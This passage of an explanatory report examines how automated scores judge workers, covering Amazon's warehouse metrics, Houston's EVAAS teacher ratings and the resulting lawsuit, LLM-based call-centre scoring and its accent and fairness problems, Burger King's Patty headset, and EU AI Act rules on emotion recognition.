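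Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* quotes its reasoning. The court held that "stow machine gun" didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed, that idle time registered only after a long pause and excluded statutory breaks, and that latency covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. It agreed with the CNIL that Amazon hadn't justified keeping every indicator for 31 days, and called this serious negligence. Amazon had not contested some smaller breaches, including a failure to inform temporary workers properly about how it used their data. The court cut the fine to €15 million.

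French law therefore limits how long Amazon can store detailed scores but lets it keep producing them. Shorter storage helps a worker who had one bad afternoon three weeks ago, but not the picker who takes time to fetch a step. The CNIL's original decision would not have helped that picker either, because the regulator never objected to a target in items per hour.

### California's quota law

California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, regulates the quotas that large warehouse employers set. Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota they must meet, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any punishment for falling short. The law bars quotas that prevent workers from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or complying with health and safety law. Employers can't punish anyone for missing a quota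 of that kind, or one they never disclosed. Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for 90 days of their own speed data.

The target in the example might not be illegal. The picker can take both breaks and fetch the step every time, but then has to hurry. The ban plainly covers a quota that nobody could meet safely, but it is harder to apply to one that a fast worker can meet safely and a slower worker can meet only by working unsafely.

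In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The commissioner accused Amazon of failing to give workers written notice of their quotas, so the case did not require a decision on whether the pace was too fast. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and judged each worker over a long period relative to the whole site's performance.

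That is hard to reconcile with the hourly numbers that workers quote to one another online. If it is accurate, though, the tricks make the standard harder to meet, because each picker who games the rate raises the site's average, and a colleague who stops to lift safely falls further behind it.

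## Houston's teacher scores and the principals who adjusted to them

Amazon says it judges each picker relative to the rest of the warehouse. The Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, judged its teachers in a similar way. A teacher scored well if their students improved more than other students on standardised tests, and from 2011 to 2015 the district could dismiss a teacher for a bad score.

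The scores came from the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the district licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a statistical model, not a language model, so it can't read a lesson plan or give reasons for a score. It matters here because a lawsuit by Houston's teachers revealed the rating bands, the district's targets for removing low scorers and sworn testimony about who could check the calculation. TalentFinder's freelancers never saw anything like this about their own scores. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas sets out much of the evidence.

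The district's leaders chose the standard, and SAS decided how to turn test results into a measure of a teacher. The district began using EVAAS in 2007 to award bonuses and later made it part of formal appraisals. "Student performance" counted for 50% of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. The rest came from "instructional practice", which principals and other appraisers judged by observing lessons, and "professional expectations". Only some teachers got an EVAAS score, because many subjects and grades had too few standardised tests. Collins (2014), in *Houston, We Have a Problem*, put the share of teachers with scores at about 30%.

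### From test results to a rating

A value-added model compares students' actual scores with the scores they would probably have earned after a typical year. *Using the Texas Value-Added Assessment System (TxVAAS) to Improve Teacher Effectiveness* (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2018) explains the simplest version, in which the software predicts each student's score from the progress of academically similar students. The real calculation has many more layers, and SAS treats the code as a trade secret, but a class of five students is enough to show the idea.

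| Student | Predicted score | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 63 | +1 |
| 2 | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| 3 | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| 4 | 55 | 52 | −3 |
| 5 | 64 | 63 | −1 |

The average gap is −1.8 points. That might just be bad luck, so the next step is to divide it by its standard error, which measures how much an average like this tends to vary by chance. The textbook formula gives a standard error of about 1.02 for these five gaps, though SAS has its own way of estimating it. The result, −1.8 / 1.02 = −1.76, is what Houston called the Teacher Gain Index. The index then determined the rating:

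| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

This teacher is rated "below". With twenty students, the same average gap and the same spread of results, the standard error would halve to about 0.51, the index would be −3.5 and the rating would be "well below". The change makes statistical sense because a gap across twenty students is less likely to be luck. But tying ratings to the standard error also means that a teacher with a small class is unlikely to get either a bad rating or a good one. Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley economist who examined EVAAS as an expert witness for the teachers, found that those with few students in the data overwhelmingly landed in the middle band. He also found that EVAAS overstated its precision and so labelled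 too many teachers as different from average, according to NEPC's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*.

Growth in test scores is a poor proxy for good teaching in some classes. A student with a predicted score of 98 out of 100 can beat the prediction by at most two points but can fall short of it by far more. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012) report in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)* that one teacher of gifted students had the highest test scores year after year and received no bonus. They add that SAS and Houston's head of human resources acknowledged this ceiling effect by email in January 2012.

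Teachers worked out which classes could hurt their scores. Many Houston students moved from Spanish to English-only lessons in fourth grade, and one teacher told the researchers that nobody wanted to teach that grade any more. Some teachers concentrated on "bubble" students, who were just below average and had the most room to raise the score. Collins found that 59% of the teachers who answered the question didn't use their EVAAS reports to change their teaching. The reports often arrived after the students had left, and many teachers couldn't tell from them what to do differently.

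### Why no teacher could check a score alone

The prediction depends on the typical progress of other teachers' students. Suppose the comparison group consists of ten classes of five, including the one above, and the district recorded all five scores in another class three points too low. Correcting them raises the average for the ten classes, and therefore typical progress, by 0.3 points. The first teacher's average gap goes from −1.8 to −2.1 and the index from −1.76 to −2.06. The rating drops to "well below", even though the scores of that teacher's own students haven't changed.

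With a thousand classes in the group, the same correction would move the average by 0.003 points, which would matter only to a teacher whose score was almost exactly on a boundary. But SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and the boundaries were sharp. Rothstein told the court there was no meaningful difference between an index of −2.01 and −1.99, even though they fell in different bands.

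Houston didn't promptly correct mistakes it knew about in teachers' scores. The district explained in a list of frequently asked questions that it could not recalculate one teacher's score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report.

To verify a score of −1.76, a teacher would have needed the code and the test results of every student in the comparison. Teachers received only a general description of the method, a list of their own students and the share of each student's teaching that the district attributed to them. Even Rothstein could not reproduce the scores. He viewed the program on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer in San Francisco, under a protective order that took months to negotiate, but this did not give him enough information.

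The district couldn't check the scores either. Unlike TalentFinder, which knew the formula it was hiding, Houston had no access to the code, because SAS withheld it. The district admitted that it had never audited the results or hired anybody to do so.

### Teachers who lost their jobs

In the spring of 2011, Houston decided not to renew 221 teachers' contracts. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins asked the district how many of the decisions rested on value-added scores and got no answer. A union official told them that more than 100 letters cited the scores. Some accounts, including *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017), blame EVAAS for all 221 decisions, which goes beyond this evidence.

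The researchers studied four of these teachers. They had each teacher's scores and observation ratings, and interviewed each one for about two and a half hours. The teachers' lawyer had hired Amrein-Beardsley as an expert witness, so this was neither a random sample nor a neutral investigation.

Teacher A had 16 EVAAS scores across four years and several subjects, eight positive and eight negative. Her supervisors had rated her about 98% for three years in a row, then 89%, and her colleagues named her Teacher of the Year in 2010. In her last year with scores, her maths index was +3.46, well into the top band. Then a new principal rated her 53.7%, and the district did not renew her contract.

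Amrein-Beardsley and Collins compare her EVAAS record to flipping a coin. Her even split of positive and negative scores doesn't prove that they were random, because an exactly average teacher would also get about as many of each. But it makes "insufficient student academic growth", one of the district's stated reasons for non-renewals, hard to defend in her case.

Teacher D's scores were mixed until the school assigned her an unusually large number of children who were moving into English-only lessons. That year she got −3.88 in reading, −3.25 in language arts and −2.36 in social studies. She may have taught these children badly, or the model's predictions for them may have been too high, and the index can't distinguish between the two.

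All of Teacher C's scores were negative. She taught remedial sixth-grade classes with students as old as 15, almost half of whom had repeated at least one year. She was the only one of the four to complete her appeal hearing. The hearing officer noted that her students had probably biased her scores and that there weren't enough consistent data to judge whether she was effective. The other three gave up their hearings and left the district or quit teaching.

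In a 2017 article for Kappan, Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger found the same instability in a larger sample, the 2012 to 2015 results of more than 1,700 Houston teachers. Over 65% of the teachers moved by two or more rating categories from one year to the next. Teachers also scored higher in schools with fewer poor students, racial-minority students and English learners. Better teachers may have chosen to work in those schools, but if so, the scores gave them another reason to stay.

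### How a second opinion stops being independent

At Amazon, a manager could excuse a gap in a worker's scans. Houston's principals had similar discretion in principle, because they rated teachers on what they saw in the classroom and their rating counted separately from EVAAS. A district can defend a crude formula by pointing to this kind of check, but the check works only if the principal's mistakes are unrelated to the formula's.

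Suppose EVAAS and the average principal each give a bad rating to one good teacher in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one good teacher in 25 gets two bad ratings. If principals copy the EVAAS ratings, one in five does, and those teachers' files look the same as if the principals had judged independently.

Houston's policies gave principals reasons to copy:

1. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, and it defined effectiveness by value-added scores.
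2. It evaluated principals partly on whether the district met its goal for removing those teachers.
3. A principal who praised a low-scoring teacher might have to justify the mismatch to a superior. Agreeing with EVAAS needed no explanation.
4. The principal could then lower the rating deliberately, or go into the classroom already expecting a poor lesson and find one.
5. A hearing officer who later opened the file would see two measures that agreed, and might take each as confirmation of the other.

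The fourth step doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A principal who has seen the score may sincerely notice more faults. The same could happen to a manager who starts a performance review from a chatbot's draft.

Copying also changes the weights. In 2014–15 EVAAS nominally counted for 30% of an appraisal and instructional practice for 50%. Imagine a teacher with 1 out of 4 on EVAAS and 3 out of 4 for professional expectations, whose principal honestly thinks the teaching deserves a 4:

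- honest rating: 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.9
- rating lowered to match EVAAS: 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Where principals matched their ratings to the scores, the formula determined 80% of the appraisal. Houston had cut the official weight of student performance from 50% to 30%, but the cut did not protect those teachers.

Some teachers described principals adjusting to the scores. One told Amrein-Beardsley and Collins that no principal wanted a superior to ask why teachers with negative growth had high evaluations. The state had classed the results of Teacher B's whole school as "unacceptable", a label that had nothing to do with what she did in her classroom. Her supervisor wrote on her form that, because of that label, she could not have earned a higher rating.

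In 2012, Collins surveyed 882 teachers in a district she disguised as "Southwest". They gave 340 explanations for mismatches between their observation ratings and EVAAS scores, and 41 of these described principals changing an observation rating to fit EVAAS. Principals raised some ratings and lowered others. One veteran teacher, whose assistant principal disliked her, had received a low rating, but it rose to "exceeds expectations" when her students' results came in.

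The principals' own answers are stronger evidence, since they were admitting something unflattering. In *Declining Morale, Diminishing Autonomy, and Decreasing Value*, Paufler (2018) analysed a survey of principals in an unnamed district whose size and use of EVAAS match Houston's. Of the 70 who replied, 40% said they were always or frequently under pressure to give lower ratings than they thought a teacher deserved, and another 34% said occasionally. The same share, 40%, said somebody had told them to recommend a minimum percentage of teachers for dismissal or non-renewal each year. One principal wrote that ratings of professional practice "must reflect the EVAAS scores".

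Only about a quarter of the district's 273 principals replied to the survey, and the angriest may have been the most likely to reply. But even if none of those who didn't reply felt any pressure, the 28 who reported feeling it always or frequently would be about a tenth of all the principals.

Not every principal adjusted observation scores to match EVAAS. In Collins's survey, 58% of teachers said their two ratings usually didn't match, and Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger found only a weak correlation between them. If all principals had copied the EVAAS scores, the correlation would have been close to perfect. But it could still be weak if principals felt pressure mainly over the ratings of the lowest-scoring teachers, who were the most likely to lose their jobs.

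Evidence from other districts also suggests that principals relied on their own observations. *Make Room Value Added* (Goldring, Neumerski and colleagues, 2015) studied six school districts with new evaluation systems and found that principals tended to rely less on test scores when making staffing decisions. Timing may have been one reason. Education Week (2014) reported on a study of eight school systems, including Houston, in which 83% of principals called timing a barrier to using the data, because value-added scores and other results arrived after they had decided on renewals. When scores arrive too late for that year's rating, the previous year's scores can still influence it.

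Houston denied having a policy of making principals align their ratings with teachers' scores. The court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. Nobody outside the district knows how many ratings principals changed. Most of the research on Houston comes from Amrein-Beardsley and her co-authors, including Collins and Paufler.

### The case for the scores

Houston had a reason to distrust principals' ratings. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins acknowledge that observation scores are probably often inflated, and that this is largely why school districts buy models like EVAAS. A formula can also protect a teacher from a hostile boss. One English teacher in Collins's survey said that principals favoured people who were "in", and that a purely data-driven score could be a relief to everyone else.

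SAS said its model was fair to teachers of disadvantaged students because it compared students with their own earlier results, which already reflect much of their background. Teachers who shared a class could each claim a percentage of the teaching. William Sanders, who developed EVAAS, maintained that teachers who moved to a very different school did just as well there. He had publicly disputed Amrein-Beardsley's criticisms years before the lawsuit (Viadero, 2008, *‘Value Added’ Pioneer Says Stinging Critique of Method Is Off-Base*).

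Even Rothstein agreed under questioning that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and effectiveness, if effectiveness means a teacher's impact on standardised test results. His concession helps the district's case a good deal, but statistics can't settle whether raising test results is what a good teacher does.

The district also argued that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of student performance to evaluate teachers, and that it had never dismissed anyone solely because of EVAAS. The court didn't accept the second point. Four teachers had received letters saying the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for a lack of student progress or for low value-added scores. But the district never came close to its target. In each school year from 2011 to 2014, between 20% and 25% of the teachers it called ineffective left.

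### The ruling of May 2017

The Houston Federation of Teachers, the local union, and several teachers sued in 2014 to stop the district from using EVAAS scores to end contracts. They didn't ask for damages. The district asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith granted the request on three of the four claims. All four relied on the US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking a person's property without due process and guarantees equal protection of the laws. A teacher's contract counts as property while it lasts.

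| Claim | The teachers' argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | They couldn't get the information they needed to challenge a score | Went forward to trial |
| Substantive due process (rationality) | The scores had no rational connection to employing effective teachers | Failed, because governments may use "blunt tools" |
| Substantive due process (vagueness) | The system didn't tell them how to earn a better score | Failed, because teachers knew that a low score could end their job and roughly how EVAAS worked |
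| Equal protection | The district made principals align observation ratings with EVAAS | Failed, because the judge did not see alignment as a way of classifying people |

The claim that survived concerned secrecy. Under earlier rulings, a school district that dismisses a teacher must explain why in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Smith relied on *Banks*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court ruled the dismissals unfair. Smith reasoned that Houston's teachers were in the same position because they couldn't recalculate their own scores. Their case was stronger in one respect, because the district itself admitted that academics were still arguing about value-added models, while nobody seriously disputes that a laboratory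 can detect cocaine.

The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said this didn't allow a public employer to violate its employees' rights. If keeping the secrets was incompatible with due process, Smith said, the district would have to give up the policy.

The district also said a hearing officer was free to give the score little weight. Smith found it hard to believe that an officer could do so when the district used EVAAS to decide which teachers were ineffective. Teacher C's hearing officer had questioned her scores, but that was before the district adopted its 15% goal and added low value-added scores to its official grounds for non-renewal in 2012.

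The ruling was narrow. Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data. If the district had given teachers everything they needed to check the calculation, it could presumably have kept dismissing teachers for scores that were correct by SAS's rules but unfair to anyone who taught gifted children. Because the equal protection claim failed, the trial would also not decide whether the district could make principals match their ratings to the formula.

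Still, the decision differed from earlier federal cases, in which challenges to value-added models had failed (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020, *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*). The decision rested on rights that teachers had as public employees with contracts, so a private employer's staff couldn't have used the same argument. Europe's gig workers have relied instead on data protection law to demand explanations.

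### The settlement and what came after

The trial never took place. In October 2017 the two sides settled on three main terms, which the union set out in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*:

- Houston would not use value-added scores to terminate a teacher for as long as the teacher had no way to test or challenge the score independently.
- It would set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to discuss teacher appraisal and make recommendations.
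- It would pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees and expenses.

Under the first term, Houston could again dismiss teachers over value-added scores if it found a vendor willing to let people check the results, though the union's president, Zeph Capo, said no contractor could or would meet that condition. The terms don't mention bonuses or observation ratings. The panel could make recommendations about how principals rate teachers, but the district didn't have to follow them.

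By then Houston had stopped using EVAAS. It ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and hadn't replaced the company by the time of the settlement, according to Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, and so may Houston's test scores, which the district had bought EVAAS to raise. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger found that the scores fell relative to the rest of Texas in several subjects between 2012 and 2015, though that doesn't show that EVAAS did any harm.

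Texas lets each district choose how to measure student growth, and value-added scores remain an option, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*. In 2023 Houston's board approved the state's appraisal system, T-TESS, for the 2023–24 school year. T-TESS requires formal observations and shorter classroom visits, so evaluations again depend heavily on what an appraiser sees. The union had sued again over teacher evaluation but dropped the case after the vote, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Houston teachers' union dismiss lawsuit against HISD superintendent*.

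The dispute has since moved to pay. In 2025 Texas created an allotment for teachers' raises, and Houston planned to distribute the money by performance. The union argued that this broke state law and would deny many teachers the full amount. A county judge partly blocked the plan, according to Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute*.

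## Software that scores every customer call

Houston went back to relying on classroom observation, while call centres have moved towards automated scoring. Supervisors used to listen to a few of each agent's calls and mark them against a checklist. Many employers now use software to mark every call.

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) compares AI scoring with the call centres of the late 1990s. Software already routed calls, set the pace and recorded conversations, but supervisors still decided how well each agent was doing.

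### From a recording to a bonus

Managers start by choosing the behaviour they want from agents. ContactBabel (2021), in a guide to automated assessment, calls this management's responsibility. A typical system then turns a call into a score in five steps:

1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
2. A classifier labels what the agent said. The simplest kind counts set phrases such as "thank you". Sentiment analysis labels language as positive, negative or neutral. A language-model judge can answer questions from a rubric, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern.
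3. A formula combines the labels into a score for the call.
4. The software averages the agent's calls over a week or a month.
5. The employer uses the average to choose whom to coach or how much bonus to pay.

Suppose two agents each take a call from a customer who was charged twice. One says, "I'm sorry, that was our mistake. The refund takes ten days and I can't speed it up." The other says, "Great news, your money is on its way!" A crude sentiment classifier would probably score the second agent higher, because "sorry", "mistake" and "can't" look negative. But only the first agent's customer knows when to expect the money, so the other may ring again tomorrow. An employer that rewards positive language gives up some candour, perhaps without meaning to.

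Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For an agent with a basic salary of £2,000 a month and a bonus of up to £300, that would be up to £120 a month, or about 5% of total pay.

### What changes when every call counts

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that human reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls. All three researchers did the work at Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring software, but they are right that small samples are unreliable. Suppose an agent takes 400 calls a month and handles 80% of them well. If a supervisor picks five at random, there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer will be good, giving the agent a score of 60% or less. Scoring all 400 calls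 removes this sampling error.

Scoring every call doesn't remove mistakes that the software makes repeatedly. Suppose two agents each handle 320 of their 400 calls well. The software wrongly fails 5% of one agent's good calls and 10% of the other's, perhaps because it transcribes the second agent's accent less accurately. If it also fails all the bad calls, the agents score 76% and 72%. With a bonus threshold of 75%, only the first gets the bonus. Scoring another 400 calls for each agent would make the difference look more reliable without correcting it.

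Supervisors make repeated mistakes too, and may dislike an accent. But a call centre usually has several supervisors with different prejudices, whereas a single program makes the same error with everyone.

Full coverage also makes some rules harsher. If any call with a serious lapse triggers a warning, and an agent has eight such calls among the 400, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 10% of the time. Software that checks every call would catch all eight, if it works. The written rule is the same, but agents can no longer expect an occasional lapse to go unnoticed.

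### What the UK research found

Pannini and Benassi studied British call centres in telecoms and finance. They surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. Their article mixes survey results with what the representatives reported or suspected, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 81.3% of agents are under constant voice recording | The survey |
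| Sentiment measures can affect variable pay by up to 40% | Interviews with union representatives |
| Some agents' scores dropped without explanation after the software arrived | Reports from workers |
| The software only analyses the technical content of a call | Assurances from managers and outside developers |
| The software may penalise accents and neurodiverse agents | Representatives' suspicions |

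The 81.3% figure is for recording, which Pannini and Benassi say "typically" includes sentiment analysis. So the share of agents whose sentiment is scored is probably somewhat lower.

Biased software could have caused the unexplained drops in scores, but so could a stricter rubric or supervisors who had scored generously before. Agents couldn't see the scoring criteria, so they couldn't tell which explanation applied or what to do differently.

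Some of these tools may analyse more than content. In *TrueVoice*, a page advertising its product to British call centres, Deloitte promises to use emotion and behaviour analytics to review "how it was said" as well as what was said. That doesn't show that any of the eight call centres uses such a product, but employers can buy the kind of tool the representatives were worried about.

### Testing the fears about accent

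An accent could lower an agent's score even if the managers' assurances are true, because the software must transcribe the call before analysing its content. Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested this at the British bank NatWest. They asked 90 people to record banking questions, such as how much they had spent at a shop, then ran the recordings through 11 set-ups of speech recognition software. They also added noise, overlapping voices and other interference. These are some of the word error rates, averaged over all the conditions:

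| Software | Scottish | Southern English | Other British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 11.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 22.2% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Whisper Turbo | 16.1% | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| Nemotron, before extra training | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% |

"Other British" includes Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire, Mancunian and Midlands speakers.

Only two of the 11 set-ups made more errors on Scottish speech than on southern English speech, so the results don't support a general claim that speech recognition works worse for Scots. But one of those two did very badly, even though the same model did well when it received the whole recording. An agent in Glasgow could therefore lose marks because an engineer chose to process calls a second at a time. Nine of the 11 set-ups made more errors on the "other British" group than on the southern English group, though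 the difference was usually small.

In a less favourable test, *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found that a different version of Whisper had a higher error rate on two collections of Scottish speech than on a standard dataset, where it got 3.64% of words wrong. But the model may have trained on that standard dataset, so accent might not explain the whole gap.

American results also vary by product. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared software from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speech from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans and 23% for Mexican Americans. The gap between African American and white speakers was ten percentage points with Apple's software, two with Amazon's and zero with IBM's.

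None of these studies scored call-centre agents, and a higher error rate need not lower a score, because some errors, such as dropping an "um", are harmless. But the software in the NatWest test also made serious mistakes, sometimes turning "60" into "sixteen" and "last quarter" into "last water". An agent who correctly told a customer to expect a refund within 60 days might appear to have promised it within 16.

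### What the words reveal about the agent

Bias could also enter after transcription. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had 18 language models evaluate 3,000 real call transcripts, then changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the agent's name for one associated with another gender or ethnic group, or adding a few words of Spanish. They used another model to check that the conversation still meant the same thing, then counted how often a yes-or-no verdict flipped.

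Between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Larger models tended to be more consistent. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

These flips show that the verdicts are unreliable, but they don't show which group is harmed. If changing a male name to a female one turned five passes into fails and five fails into passes, ten verdicts would flip but the pass rate would stay the same. Some women would still get wrong scores. To show that a model treats women worse, the researchers would need to report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

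The flip rate also counts verdicts that flip after a change of style. In one test, the agent's "I understand" became "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". The researchers argue that such a change shouldn't affect the verdict if the agent solves the problem equally well. Many employers would counter that warmth is part of the job. The employer has to say whether it wants extra sympathy or just a solution before anyone can call such a flip an error.

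The evidence on neurodiversity is more indirect. *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) summarises earlier findings that autistic people's pitch can be unusually varied or flat, and that they may pause differently. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who build human-like AI, cites research warning that voice analysis may misclassify autistic speech as "monotonous". So a tool that scores tone could easily rate an autistic agent's ordinary voice as bored. A tool that scores only transcripts wouldn't detect flat pitch, but it might still mark the agent down for blunt wording.

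Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested the effect of disability by adding neutral mentions of things like a screen reader to the transcript. This shows whether mentioning a disability changes a model's evaluation, but it reveals little about how the model would evaluate an autistic agent who talks differently and never mentions being autistic.

### What a manager's override can fix

In some of the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, agents can ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, but in others such a review is hard to get. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them.

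The finding is about workers' feelings, so it doesn't show that managers make the scores more accurate. They may, since a manager willing to listen to the recording could correct the error for an agent whose "60 days" became "16 days". The finding also comes from comparing workplaces that may differ in other ways. A call centre with a strong union and decent managers might have both an easy appeals process and less resentment of the software. People may also appreciate a hearing even when it doesn't change the result.

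Overrides can make comparisons between agents less accurate. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of their 400 calls well, but the software wrongly fails 32 good calls for each, so both score 72%. One agent successfully challenges all 32, which raises their score to the correct 80%. The other is too busy or too nervous to complain and stays at 72%. The average error has halved, but the scores now show a gap between two equally good agents. If the higher scorer gets a bonus, it goes to the agent who challenged the scores.

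Agents also have no reason to challenge a score that is too high. A process that reviews only complaints will raise some scores that are too low and leave the ones that are too high, so scores drift upwards.

The manager's review may not be an independent second opinion. Houston's principals had reasons to match their ratings to the formula, and a call-centre manager who sees a score of 40% before playing the call might also listen for faults. Pannini and Benassi found that many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked.

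Language models have a similar weakness. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that the models were least consistent when given information about the agent's history. One version put scores from the previous ten reviews above the transcript, and another added old coaching notes such as "needs more empathy". This flipped up to 16.4% of verdicts. An agent who once got an unfair score could get another partly because of the first. Employers can avoid this by hiding past scores from both the model and the manager until each has judged the call.

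To find out whether overrides improve accuracy, an employer could take a random sample of calls, including ones that nobody challenged, and have experienced reviewers mark them without seeing any scores. It could then check whether the final scores are closer to the reviewers' marks than the software's original scores were. The reviewers would still be applying the employer's idea of a good call. If the rubric gives more points for cheerful language than for candour, accurate overrides will enforce that preference more consistently.

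### Counting "thank you" at Burger King

In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets with an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Patty, which runs on OpenAI's technology, tells workers how to make menu items and alerts managers when a drinks machine runs low. It can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers, according to *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026).

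The words are a proxy for friendliness, and an unusually easy one to understand. A worker who mumbles "thank you" while handing over the wrong order counts as courteous, but one who remembers a regular's order and asks about her new job may get no credit. Workers can also raise the count by saying "please" more often, without being any friendlier.

Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, said the company had asked franchise owners and customers how to measure friendliness (Ellichipuram, 2026). Giving customers some say in the standard is a better start than simply accepting a vendor's definition, but customers who say they like to hear "thank you" may mean that they like feeling welcome. Roux also said the company was working on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*. Tone might distinguish a mumbled thanks from a sincere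 one, but measuring it would bring in the problems with accents and autistic speech.

The company told the Associated Press, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," and described the words as one of many signals that help managers understand service patterns. eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) reports that managers see aggregated figures, but Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* states that Patty scores workers on friendliness. The company's account is more specific and fits the reports of a score for each restaurant.

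An aggregated figure protects workers only if the group is large enough. If one person takes every drive-through order on a quiet shift, a manager who can see the restaurant's score for that shift can see how that person scored. Averaging across a restaurant also may not remove bias caused by speech recognition, because colleagues who live in the same neighbourhood may share an accent.

Burger King's denial matters because other fast-food companies do use individual scores. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an app called Drivosity that rates Domino's delivery drivers from 1 to 100. Managers reprimand drivers who score below 85, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app, which prevents them from working. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called scoring workers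 on warmth or friendliness "sort of pseudoscience" (quoted in EPIC's *Fast Company*).

Reports differ on how widely Burger King planned to use Patty. Deseret News (2026) reported that the company expected to offer BK Assistant, the wider web and app platform, nationwide by the end of 2026, and distinguished that platform from the headset pilot. The Jerusalem Post reported that Patty itself would reach 7,000 North American restaurants by then. In late November 2026, Wilkins said Burger King was using Patty to monitor drive-through workers but didn't say in how many restaurants.

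### Europe's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban may cover sentiment analysis of call-centre agents, depending largely on whether the software analyses the voice or the transcript.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A recording of how somebody speaks can qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also limit the workplace ban to inferences from biometric data. Under them, an employer can't use an agent's pitch and volume to infer that the agent is angry, but the ban doesn't cover software that infers the same anger from written text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge might still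 apply the ban when the text is a transcript of a voice recording.

Counting courtesy words, as Patty does, would probably also fall outside the ban, since it doesn't require inferring what the worker feels. Scoring tone would be riskier if Burger King used it to infer a worker's mood.

The distinction makes some sense. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science of reading emotions from biometric data, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. But it also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which is just as large when the software works from a transcript. Losing £120 for sounding negative probably matters as much to an agent whether the software flagged a flat voice or the word "can't".

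Transcript scoring does fall under another part of the Act, which classes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers as "high-risk". Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

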